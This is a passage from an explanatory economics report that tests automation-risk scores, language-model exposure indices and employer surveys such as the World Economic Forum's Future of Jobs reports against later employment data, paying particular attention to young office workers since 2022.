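| Higher-risk jobs | Score of 0.7 or more | Riskier half of occupations |
| Growth in higher-risk jobs | 7.4% | 6% |
| Growth in other jobs | 10.9% | 18% |

In both studies, employment grew in the riskier jobs, but more slowly than in other jobs. In the American data, the difference of 3.5 percentage points could have been chance. Using the full range of scores instead of a single cut-off gave a clearer result. Employment in an occupation with a score of 1 grew by about 6.6 percentage points less over the five years than in one with a score of 0.

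Coelli and Borland then asked whether the scores add anything to the older routine-task approach. They sorted the occupations into that approach's four groups and compared jobs within the same group. The gap shrank from 6.6 points to 2.7, which could easily be due to chance. The scores alone explained 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations, the four groups alone explained 8.2%, and both together explained 8.4%. Routine cognitive jobs grew by about 1%, while each of the other groups grew by 11% to 12%. A forecaster who expected office and sales work to stagnate would have done better than one who used the nine traits and the Gaussian process.

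Frey and Osborne's scores added nothing useful to the routine-task approach, mostly because the two methods overlap. About 81% of employment in routine cognitive jobs was high-risk by their scores, against 12% in non-routine cognitive jobs. The scores also added nothing useful to another measure of routine work, based on job descriptions from around 1970. The routine-task approach was not a strong predictor either, since over 90% of the variation had other causes.

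The OECD is much more favourable, calling its estimates "good predictors of subsequent employment growth". This is compatible with Coelli and Borland's finding. Georgieff and Milanez's averages of 6% and 18% show that riskier occupations grew less, while Coelli and Borland mainly tested whether a forecaster needed the risk scores to know that. Professional jobs had been growing faster than clerical and factory jobs for decades before 2012, so a forecaster who extended that trend would also have expected slow growth in most of the riskier half.

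The equal weighting also helps explain why the OECD's gap is so much wider. Computing professionals, whose numbers grew by 51%, count as much in its averages as all sales workers. When the OECD weighted occupations by size, average growth across the 21 countries fell from 12% to 8.4%. One exception to the ranking was food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk, at 50%, but the second-fastest growth.

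Across countries, the risk estimates did not predict slower growth. Countries with more jobs at risk in 2012 did at least as well afterwards as the others, and the OECD reported in its short summary that their employment grew faster. One possible reason is that lower prices raised demand, but with only 21 countries, many other explanations are possible.

Job counts also may not show which workers were harmed. In 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. The employment rate of the less educated group still kept pace with that of other groups, largely because the number of people with little education was falling too. The remaining workers in that group became more concentrated in the riskiest jobs.

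### Tests that run to 2021

Cebulla (2024), in *The time-less threat of automation*, compared five sets of risk scores with employment data from the Australian censuses of 2011, 2016 and 2021. He looked separately at manufacturing, finance, computing and professional services, public services, and shops and wholesalers. Frey and Osborne's scores had no statistically significant relation to employment change in any of these industries. Three of the other sets had a significant relation in some industries, but sometimes in the unexpected direction. In manufacturing, for example, the occupations that one index rated most automatable grew while total employment fell by a fifth.

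Cebulla's data cannot show whether the machines could not do the work or whether firms did not buy them. He describes Australia as a reluctant innovator, and in 2018 its manufacturers had about a third as many robots per worker as the world average. The country was also still recovering from the pandemic during the 2021 census.

ITIF's *Oops*, an article from a US think tank that favours automation, offers a rougher check using American data from 2013 to 2021. It reports that the number of insurance underwriters grew by 16.4% despite their risk score of 0.99, and that the number of recreational therapists, who had the lowest score of all 702 occupations, fell by 8.9%. Such examples are easy to pick from a list this long, so the correlation of 0.26 between higher risk and weaker job growth is more useful. It means that the scores explained about 7% of the variation. *Oops* also describes the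 47% as jobs that would probably disappear, a claim that Frey and Osborne did not make.

### Technical potential or a forecast

Frey and Osborne's main defence is that they never predicted job losses. They wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They estimated what technology could do over an unspecified number of years, leaving out wages, equipment prices, regulation, public resistance and any jobs that new technology might create. On this reading, the 47% is a forecast of capability, and growing employment in high-risk occupations does not refute it. The longer of their two horizons also runs to 2033.

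Elsewhere in the paper, Frey and Osborne go further and predict what employers will do. They write that high-risk occupations are "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon" and that the scale of probabilities "can be seen as a rough timeline". They argue that truck driving "will soon be automated", and they expect computers to replace mainly low-wage workers in the near future. Readers who took the 47% as a forecast of lost jobs ignored the paper's section on limitations, but the pages before that section gave some support for their reading.

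The stronger claims have done badly so far. Employment in the occupations that Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over "relatively soon" grew by 7.4% in five years, and people still drive nearly all trucks. Later automation could still prove them right about some of these jobs by 2033, although "relatively soon" would then have meant up to twenty years.

The cautious version is harder to refute, mainly because it doesn't specify who would decide that a job had become automatable, or by what date. It can still be partly checked, because the experts answered a question about the equipment of 2013, and for some occupations their answer was plainly wrong.

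### Personal care aides and accountants

Personal care aides help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and keep house. Frey and Osborne give them a score of 0.74, so all of them count towards the 47%. Home health aides do similar work, often for the same kinds of clients, but score 0.39. Coelli and Borland report that the number of personal care aides rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018.

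That growth alone does not contradict a claim about technical potential, because more people needed care at home and the method does not account for demand. But the score is also hard to defend as a measure of technical potential. Frey and Osborne themselves explain that homes are difficult for robots because they are cluttered and full of irregular objects, and they doubted that engineers would fully solve this within two decades. They also list care for others as a bottleneck. The experts had not labelled either kind of aide, so the 0.74 came entirely from the model. It probably reflects low ratings for traits such as negotiation and originality, and the fact that the model did not treat physical work as an obstacle.

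The experts mislabelled accountants and auditors. They gave the occupation a 1, meaning that equipment available in 2013 could do every task, and the model then scored it at 0.94. O*NET listed 17 tasks for the job. Some, such as checking journal entries against an inventory, suited a computer. Others included interviewing workers about how they record transactions, advising managers on operations, supervising audits and designing accounting systems. Coelli and Borland find it difficult to see how the experts could have agreed on a 1 after reading this list.

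They also point to the assumption that enough data would be available. Much of an auditor's work is obtaining information that a company has not yet organized, and assuming the data is available leaves out that part of the job. The same problem affects other labels. Of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations labeled 1, 12 have average or above-average O*NET ratings for gathering information.

BLS counted about 1.3 million accountants and auditors in 2012 and about 1.6 million in 2023. Frey and Osborne's high-risk label for the occupation was wrong about the technology their paper described, but it may look better with time, because software can do far more of the work now than it could in 2013.

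### Creative work and the order of automation

Frey and Osborne expected machines to reach creative and social work last. They put the probability of automation at 0.04 for writers and 0.08 for graphic designers, compared with 0.96 for restaurant cooks. But generative AI that writes text and draws pictures spread to hundreds of millions of users while robots still could not run an ordinary restaurant kitchen. This reversal is evidence against the ranking as a forecast of what machines can do, whatever happens to the number of writers or cooks.

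Frey and Osborne returned to the subject in 2023. *'Generative AI is not yet an automation technology'*, a Fortune article (Meyer, 2023), reports that they thought the bottlenecks to automation they had identified still held. They argued that AI could imitate Shakespeare but could not aim for something entirely new, and that personal contact would become more valuable as machines took over online communication. Frey said the technology still needed a person to supervise it, a judgement that has dated quickly as AI systems have begun to finish long tasks alone. He and Osborne declined to publish a new figure to replace the 47%.

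For their 2018 index, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started with what existing AI tools could do, such as recognising images and modelling language, and then looked for jobs that used those abilities. When Cebulla compared the five sets of scores, the other four generally rose from managers to labourers, while this one was highest for managers and professionals. Most exposure scores researchers have built for language models follow the same pattern as the 2018 index.

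## Exposure scores for language models, tested on employment since 2022

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write and analyse text, which Frey and Osborne had scored as work fairly safe from automation. Researchers have since built new exposure scores based on what these models can do. Most of these scores don't predict job losses or include a date, but economists use them to choose which workers to compare when they look for AI's effect on employment.

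### Four ways to score an occupation

Felten, Raj and Seamans match advances in AI to human abilities. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, describe the steps. The index starts from a list of AI applications that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, had drawn up. People then rated how closely each application relates to each of the 52 abilities in O*NET, such as oral expression and finger dexterity. Adding up an ability's ratings gives its exposure, R, and an occupation's score is a weighted average of R:

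score = Σ(R × importance × level) / Σ(importance × level)

Importance and level are O*NET's ratings of how much the job needs the ability. Suppose a job needs only two abilities, with R values of 6 and 2, and the first gets three times the weight of the second. The score is (3 × 6 + 2) / 4 = 5. A high score means the job depends on abilities related to AI, so AI could replace the worker or make her more productive.

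The economist Michael Webb used patents instead. He took verb-noun pairs from AI patents and looked for the same pairs in each occupation's task descriptions (Steele and Cruz, 2026, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*). If many patents describe ways to classify images, jobs that involve classifying images score high. Patents can be a poor guide to future technology. Sartor and colleagues point out that Webb's separate score for robots reflects the programmed factory machines of past decades.

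In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors had human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judge tasks directly, by whether access to a language model could halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. The resulting scores became the standard ones, and most of the employment studies below use them.

The newest scores are based on what people use AI for. Economists at Anthropic sort conversations with Claude by O*NET task. A task scores zero if it appears fewer than 100 times, or if Eloundou's raters gave it less than half the maximum score. Otherwise it scores from 0.5, if people only use Claude for help with the task, to 1, if they hand the whole task over.

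### Scoring the lease checkers

The lease checkers in this invented example have 20 tasks that take equal time, and software could perform or speed up 12 of them. Eloundou's rubric gives each task one of four labels. The table takes the labels and their usual weights from *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) and adds made-up tasks.

| Label | Could AI halve the time? | Example | Tasks | Weight |
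|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | No | Calming an angry tenant in the office | 8 | 0 |
| E1 | Yes, with a chatbot alone | Comparing the deposit with the legal limit | 6 | 1 |
| E2 | Yes, with extra software | Searching the firm's files for the same landlord | 5 | 0.5 |
| E3 | Yes, if it can read images | Checking the inventory against photographs | 1 | 0.5 |

The score is (6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 20 = 45%. Counting only the six tasks a chatbot can do alone gives 30%, and giving full credit for the six half-weighted tasks as well gives 60%. Mouchel and colleagues call the weight "a choice that no data can settle", because it gives credit for software that nobody has built yet.

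The choice of weight also affects estimates of how many workers are exposed. Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models rate all 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks in O*NET, using a rubric updated for the AI agents of 2026, and then adjusted the scores to fit observed use of Claude. They found fewer exposed workers than Eloundou's scores imply when they used the usual weight of one half, but more when they counted only E1 tasks.

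The labels can be unstable. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), the same three researchers asked a model to label tasks from their descriptions alone. Changing only the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, changed more than 20% of the labels. When the models also received news reports and research on what AI can do, the figure fell below 1.6%, though more consistent labels are not necessarily more accurate.

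### How far the scores disagree

Scores for what AI could do are far higher than scores for what people use it to do. Eloundou's method gives general paediatricians a score of 48%. Across all occupations, Anthropic's usage score averages 8% and never exceeds 73%, and only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match have a score above zero. Low use of Claude does not prove that AI can't do the work. Lawyers, for example, may use specialised legal products instead.

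The seven scores that Steele and Cruz compared also rank jobs very differently, but those published since 2020 all tend to rise with a job's pay and complexity. *AI and jobs: A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) also found that the measures converge in rating high-wage work as more exposed.

*The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026) splits O*NET's work activities into 15,817 small steps and groups them by the similarity of their descriptions. Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores rank physical work with tools as the most exposed group and planning and design as the least. GPT-4's ratings rank planning and design as the most exposed and physical work with tools as the least. Across 618 occupations, jobs with a larger share of language work tended to have lower 2013 scores, with a correlation of −0.40.

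Clerical work scored high in 2013 and still does, so the rest of the ranking did not simply reverse. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Eloundou's scores and counts office support among the highly exposed groups. Computing and mathematical jobs come first in its list at 0.74, and construction comes last at 0.07. Construction includes roofers, whom Frey and Osborne had scored at 0.90.

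Gao and Huang think part of the reversal comes from what each generation of researchers counted as automation. Eloundou's rubric covers language models and the software around them, so a roofer scores low however good robots become. Sartor and colleagues applied the Felten method to robotics and got higher scores for low-paid, physical jobs. Pile-driver operators ranked first of 774 occupations and telemarketers 772nd. A student who takes up a trade because of its low language-model score may be choosing a job with a high robotics score.

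A single exposure score is best read as a forecast of which jobs would be affected first, on the unstated assumption that one particular technology spreads and others don't change. Even language models themselves have changed since they were scored. Economists in 2026 still use labels from 2023, when the models could not yet carry out long tasks on their own.

### National employment figures show no break

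If AI were removing jobs on a large scale, employment in exposed occupations should have fallen relative to other occupations. In the most recent national test, reported on 14 October 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The Lab had reached a similar result a year earlier. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure stayed steady for the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

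Recent graduates are a more sensitive group to watch, since many look for office jobs and none has seniority to protect them. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared them with older graduates and with young people who had no degree, using data through August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group that summer. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

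Frank and colleagues cite Danish research with similar results. It found that nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported their use, but it found no measurable effect on earnings.

These results rule out a collapse in office employment. They are much weaker evidence against a decline in one age group, because the monthly survey has few respondents of a given age in a given occupation.

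### Young workers in payroll records

The largest estimated effect comes from the payroll data of ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou's scores. Among workers aged 22 to 25, they compared the two most exposed fifths with the other three.

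Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (1 − 89/110). Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, which may include people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs.

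The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a widely cited figure of 13%, which an update raised to 16%. Both came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 19% figure comes from a simpler comparison without that adjustment, which already showed a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. The gap has therefore widened by four percentage points in about a year, less than the six points found by comparing 13% with 19%.

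Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change for them barely affects the total.

Employers made the reduction mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers also left their jobs less often than before, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and other jobs, although the data omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office work.

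The most specific evidence that AI has affected employment comes from data on how people use it. Anthropic's data separate conversations in which people delegate a task to Claude from those in which they work on it together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included both kinds of use, along with total use, in one statistical model. An increase of one standard deviation in delegation, a typical difference between occupations, was associated with about 10% lower employment among workers aged 22 to 25. Collaboration had no significant association with employment in that age group and a small positive one among workers in their forties. Interest rates or a general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern.

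The size of the effect outside ADP's customers is uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the gap was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The gaps are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing much better than others. A revision to the survey's population weights may explain part of the discrepancy.

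Government employment records support the direction of the result. In *You're (not) Hired*, the economist L. C. Tucker (2026) grouped jobs by industry and state and compared the most exposed fifth of groups with the rest. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed groups over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but stayed stable in less exposed industries. Hiring dropped immediately, which fits the launch date but makes replacement by AI less plausible, since few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

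Employers might have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do later. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that tested this by showing employers evidence of AI's abilities. The employers raised their estimates of how much office work machines could do but did not change their hiring plans to match.

### Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom

Frank and colleagues looked for when exposed jobs began to deteriorate. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. This risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in exposed groups than in others. The gap began to close in early 2022, and in some later quarters it disappeared. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the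 risk in the most exposed groups stopped rising.

Their model showed a large "ChatGPT effect" before they added interest rates and allowed rates to affect exposed groups differently. In the revised model, exposure after ChatGPT's release explained less than a thousandth of the variation in risk and was not statistically significant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about interest rates. When they controlled for each occupation's estimated sensitivity to rate changes, the result for young workers barely changed. The table shows results with this and other controls, for firms they could follow from 2018. Each figure is the change in employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus the change in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points, from November 2022 to June 2026. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate less than about twice its standard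 error could easily be due to chance.

| Differences the model adjusts for | Ages 22–25 | Ages 35–40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | +0.1 (3.1) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −1.1 (3.1) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | +1.5 (3.9) |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 (5.3) | +1.3 (4.8) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | +1.4 (5.0) |

The interest-rate control may miss what happened to office work in 2022 because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods. But the gap for young workers also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which the interest-rate explanation does not predict. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment through mid-2025.

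The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Unemployment claims cover people who have lost a job, whereas the payroll study found a fall in hiring. A graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from the class of 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. These gaps also opened before ChatGPT's release.

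The payroll data also show an earlier decline. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when many office jobs could continue from home. That gain was gone by November 2022, and by June 2026 relative employment had fallen another 17 points. The average decline was between 0.4 and 0.5 points a month both before and after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that if a temporary boom were simply ending, the decline should have stopped once relative employment returned to its old level. This is a good reason to look for another cause after 2022, but the steady average pace does little to show when that cause began.

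Over-hiring by technology firms appears to explain little of the estimate for young workers. The estimate hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computing occupations, and it shrank only slightly when they removed technology firms.

### Remote work, education and slow hiring

Junior employees are harder to train at a distance, so the spread of remote work could have reduced entry-level hiring by itself. Steele and Cruz describe a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler which found that remote work explains the fall better than AI does. The study covered job advertisements and new hires in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026. But in ADP's data, most of the gap remains after adjusting for remote work. The two explanations are difficult to separate because jobs that people can do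 from home mostly involve text and computers. Lambert and Schindler put the correlation between the two traits at 0.7.

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference in the table, cutting the estimate roughly in half. Whether to adjust for it depends on why educated workers are struggling. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjustment removes a real distortion and the lower figure is better. But if the reason is that AI is good at the written knowledge universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Few direct comparisons are possible because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. However, the gap also appears among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which favours AI as the explanation.

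Frank and colleagues used millions of university syllabuses to measure how much of a graduate's course material language models could handle. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more exposed courses found work faster, and they earned more in their first job when they entered highly exposed occupations. These findings are evidence against the idea that AI has made graduates' knowledge worthless.

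American employers have also been hiring few people of any kind while keeping the staff they have. This hurts young people most, because they depend on new openings. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the think tank EPI, treats the low hiring rate as a major cause of graduates' difficulties and finds no large AI-related job losses in high-tech industries. The economists William Rodgers and Kassens also emphasize slow hiring but partly blame AI. According to Higher Ed Dive, they attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI-related skills. That would mean AI makes it harder for applicants without those skills to get hired, which is different from software doing their work.

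### Predicting use and predicting jobs

Exposure scores are reasonably good at predicting where people use AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by Claude conversations, young workers' employment followed much the same pattern as under Eloundou's ratings. Mouchel and colleagues found that their updated scores are better than Eloundou's at distinguishing tasks with observed AI use from other tasks. However, Anthropic's usage score is biased in favor of Eloundou's ratings because it assigns zero to every task those ratings ruled out, even if people use Claude for it.

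Agreement between scores is also weak evidence about causes. The payroll result holds under five alternative measures, with young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth falling by 10% to 13%. But the recent measures all tend to separate office work from manual work, so anything else that reduced office employment after 2022 would produce similar agreement. Differences in local adoption are better evidence. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least, although those states differ in many other ways.

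The scores are poor predictors of net employment. In ADP's data, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs did not shrink overall. Exposure can even coincide with growth. Steele and Cruz describe an analysis of nearly 22,000 firms by the payments company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs, in which the heaviest spenders on AI increased their staff by 10.2% over two years, mostly in entry-level roles. Steele and Cruz doubt that AI caused all of this growth, because the firms spent only about $33 a month per employee and growing firms may buy more software anyway.

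Substitution is clearest where clients buy single tasks. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% in online freelance markets, while demand for AI-related work grew. A freelance translation is close to a single exposed task, whereas most employees do many tasks that a client cannot order separately.

New firms could offset some of the lost hiring, and ADP's data under-represent small businesses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports more jobs at newly opened workplaces in industries where AI suits the tasks of starting a business. The difference equals 5.7% of 2019 employment, but its standard error is also 5.7%, so the true effect could be zero or twice as large.

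Economists still disagree about how much of the young workers' gap AI has caused. The OECD, quoted in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), says language models' role in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited". Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect a larger role but, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), say they cannot yet settle the question. A general recovery in hiring would be a better test than the launch of ChatGPT was. The gap should shrink as firms start recruiting again if high interest rates and cautious employers caused it, but young people in exposed occupations should stay behind if firms now give the work to AI.

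## Employer surveys compared with what firms later reported

Employers decide whom to hire, so surveys of their plans should contain information that exposure scores lack. The best-known series collects large companies' expectations for the next four or five years and converts them into job totals for much of the world. More recently, central banks have asked thousands of executives how AI will affect their own firms.

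### Job totals from the World Economic Forum

The World Economic Forum, the Swiss-based organisation behind the annual Davos meeting, has published five editions of its *Future of Jobs* report. Each relies on a survey of senior staff at large employers, mostly heads of personnel. Its employment forecasts, in millions of jobs, were:

| Edition | Employers surveyed | Period | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net |
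|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 371 | 2015–20 | 7.1 | 2.0 | −5.1 |
| 2018 | 313 | 2018–22 | 75 | 133 | +58 |
| 2020 | 291 | 2020–25 | 85 | 97 | +12 |
| 2023 | 803 | 2023–27 | 83 | 69 | −14 |
| 2025 | over 1,000 | 2025–30 | 92 | 170 | +78 |

The net figure changes sign three times in nine years. Much of this movement comes from the way the Forum produced the totals.

The 2018 edition gives enough detail to follow the calculation. The 313 companies surveyed employed about 15 million people and expected to lose 0.98 million of those jobs and add 1.74 million. The Forum extended these rates to everyone who works for a large firm outside farming worldwide, which produced the well-known forecast of 75 million lost jobs. Dividing the published totals by the companies' own figures gives a multiplier of about 76 for both losses and gains.

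The 2016 edition covered economies with about 1.86 billion workers, so its forecast of 7.1 million lost jobs amounted to 0.4% of that workforce. In 2018 the surveyed companies expected to lose 6.6% of their jobs. Changes in machines over those two years can't explain such a large increase, but a change in what the Forum counted could.

In 2020, scaling up the survey answers turned an expected net loss into a net gain. The surveyed companies expected shrinking roles to fall by 6.4 percentage points as a share of their workforce and growing roles to rise by 5.7 points, but the published totals had 12 million more jobs created than lost.

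For the two latest editions, the Forum combined employers' answers with employment data from the International Labour Organization. The 2023 totals cover 673 million jobs, and the 2025 totals cover 1.2 billion. If employers had given the same answers in 2025 as in 2023, the larger base would have raised the totals to 148 million lost jobs and 123 million new ones. Expected losses fell from 12% of jobs to 8%.

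The more recent of these totals include the effects of ageing populations, climate policy and slow economic growth, though readers often take them as forecasts about automation. In the 2025 edition, farm work has the largest expected growth of any occupation. Employers attributed only 9 million of the 92 million expected job losses to AI and information processing, and expected the same technologies to create 11 million jobs.

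Nobody can properly score the employment forecasts, which have drawn more attention than anything else in the series. Three of the five forecast periods have ended, but the later editions do not report how many jobs the surveyed companies went on to cut or add. National totals are a poor substitute because the Forum was forecasting the effect of disruptive change, not total employment. US employment alone grew by more than 8 million between 2015 and 2019, for example, but that growth does not disprove the 2016 forecast of a net loss. The pandemic then distorted the totals for that forecast's final year.

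### How much of the work machines would do

The same surveys include a forecast of automation adoption that is easier to check. The Forum asked employers what share of working hours machines accounted for at the time and what share they expected a few years later.

| Edition | Machine share at the time | Expected share | Share in later editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022 | 33% in 2020, 34% in 2023 |
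| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 | 34% in 2023, different question in 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 | Not yet due |
| 2025 | 22% mainly machines, 30% people and machines together | About a third each by 2030 | Not yet due |

In the World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report 2018, employers expected the share of work done by machines to rise by 13 percentage points in four years. The 2023 edition, published after that period ended, put the rise at five points. The employers' forecast was off by eight points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by five. In the 2020 edition, employers expected the share to rise another 14 points by 2025, but almost three years later it had risen by one point.

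The 2025 edition added a category for work that people and machines do together, which makes the 2020 forecast hard to score. If the shared work is split evenly, machines' share is 37%. Reaching the expected 47% would require crediting machines with more than four fifths of the shared work. The forecast was probably too high, but the change of question makes this less certain.

These numbers are rough because companies do not keep records of machine hours, so respondents were guessing about the present as well as the future. Different companies answered each survey, and a change of one or two points could come from the change in sample. Employers may also have automated more than the later shares suggest. Suppose machines do 29 of every 100 hours of work and then take over 13 more, as planned. If staff fill the 13 free hours with new tasks, the total rises to 113 hours and the machine share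 is 37%, not 42%. Part of the shortfall could therefore be new work for people, which is good for employment, but the forecast of the machine share would still be wrong.

Employers lowered their expectations for automation from 47% to 42% in the 2023 edition. They answered that survey around the time of ChatGPT's release, just as the technology began to improve quickly.

### Nearly 6,000 executives on their own firms

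Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, avoided most of the Forum's problems by asking executives only about AI in their own firms. They put the same questions to nearly 6,000 executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia ran the surveys. Staff on the American and British surveys recruit executives by telephone and do not pay them, which matters because paid online surveys of senior managers can attract many impostors.

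The table shows the average effect of AI on the number of employees, as the executives estimated it.

| | Firms reporting no effect so far | Past three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | −0.09% | −1.2% |
| United Kingdom | 89% | −0.14% | −1.4% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | Small cut |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | Gains and cuts equally common |
| All four | Over 90% | About zero | −0.7% |

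British and American executives expected AI to cut jobs at least ten times as fast in the next three years as it had in the last three. Their own experience gave them almost no basis for this forecast, though it could be right because the technology is changing quickly.

The averages are less precise than they look because executives chose among only five options, from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, so a firm that plans to halve its staff counts the same as one that plans to cut 6%. Across the four countries, 18% of firms expected a small cut and 8% a large one, which together contribute −1.05% to the average. The 11% of firms that expected growth bring the average back to −0.7%. If the large cuts averaged 15% instead of 7.5%, and nothing else changed, the average would be −1.3%.

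Yotzov and colleagues translate the 0.7% into about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. That total is probably too low as a summary of their own data, because the 0.7% is weighted by each country's number of responses, not its number of workers. In the United States alone, 1.2% of about 160 million workers is 1.9 million.

Employees were more hopeful than executives. About 3,000 American workers surveyed in December 2025 expected, on average, that AI would raise employment at their firm by 0.5% over three years. The average forecast from American executives was −1.2%, which is a better comparison than the usual −0.7% because that figure includes executives in other countries. Either the employees or the executives have the direction wrong. Executives know more about hiring plans, but they may know less about how much of the work AI really does, since they used it for only an hour and a half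 a week on average.

A smaller group of British executives, all of whom expected AI to reduce their workforce, said about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. This is consistent with the American payroll data on young workers.

The British survey had included the same questions in early 2025, when executives expected a three-year cut of 0.8%. Within a year, the expected cut had grown to 1.4%. The country and the questions were the same both times, so this is reasonable evidence that British executives had become more pessimistic.

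### The summer 2026 wave

The next wave, in summer 2026, covered nearly 9,000 executives and added Canada, Mexico and South Africa. Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, reports that executives again saw almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years, and this time also expected little over the next three.

The headline averages cover different countries, so they don't show that executives dropped their forecast of job cuts within about eight months. Only a comparison limited to the original four countries could show that. The new countries could have raised the average even if nobody in the original four had changed an answer. A larger share of German responses could also have raised it, because German executives expected smaller cuts than American and British executives from the start.

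The new countries could account for the whole change only if their executives were very optimistic. As a rough calculation, suppose 6,000 responses came from the original four countries, still with an average of −0.7%, and 3,000 came from the new ones. For the overall average to reach zero, executives in the new countries would have to expect AI to raise employment by 1.4%. But in an earlier survey, in December 2025, Canadian firms expected small net job losses over three years, according to the Bank of Canada's *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (2026). Expected job losses in the original countries therefore probably shrank, but by an unknown amount.

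Although the average was near zero, more than 40% of firms in the summer wave expected AI to affect their employment, with expected gains and losses roughly cancelling out. In the winter wave, the share was 37%.

The two waves also allow an early check of an adoption forecast. In the winter, 69% of firms used some form of AI and 75% expected to use it within three years. By the summer, 78% were using it. The added countries complicate this comparison as well, but adoption in Britain alone had risen from 61% to 71% during 2025, so the three-year forecast was almost certainly too low. These executives underestimated how many firms would use AI, whereas the Forum's employers had overestimated how much of the work machines would do. A firm can count as using AI by paying for a single chatbot subscription, which may be why adoption rises so much faster than machines' share of the work.

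### The CFO survey

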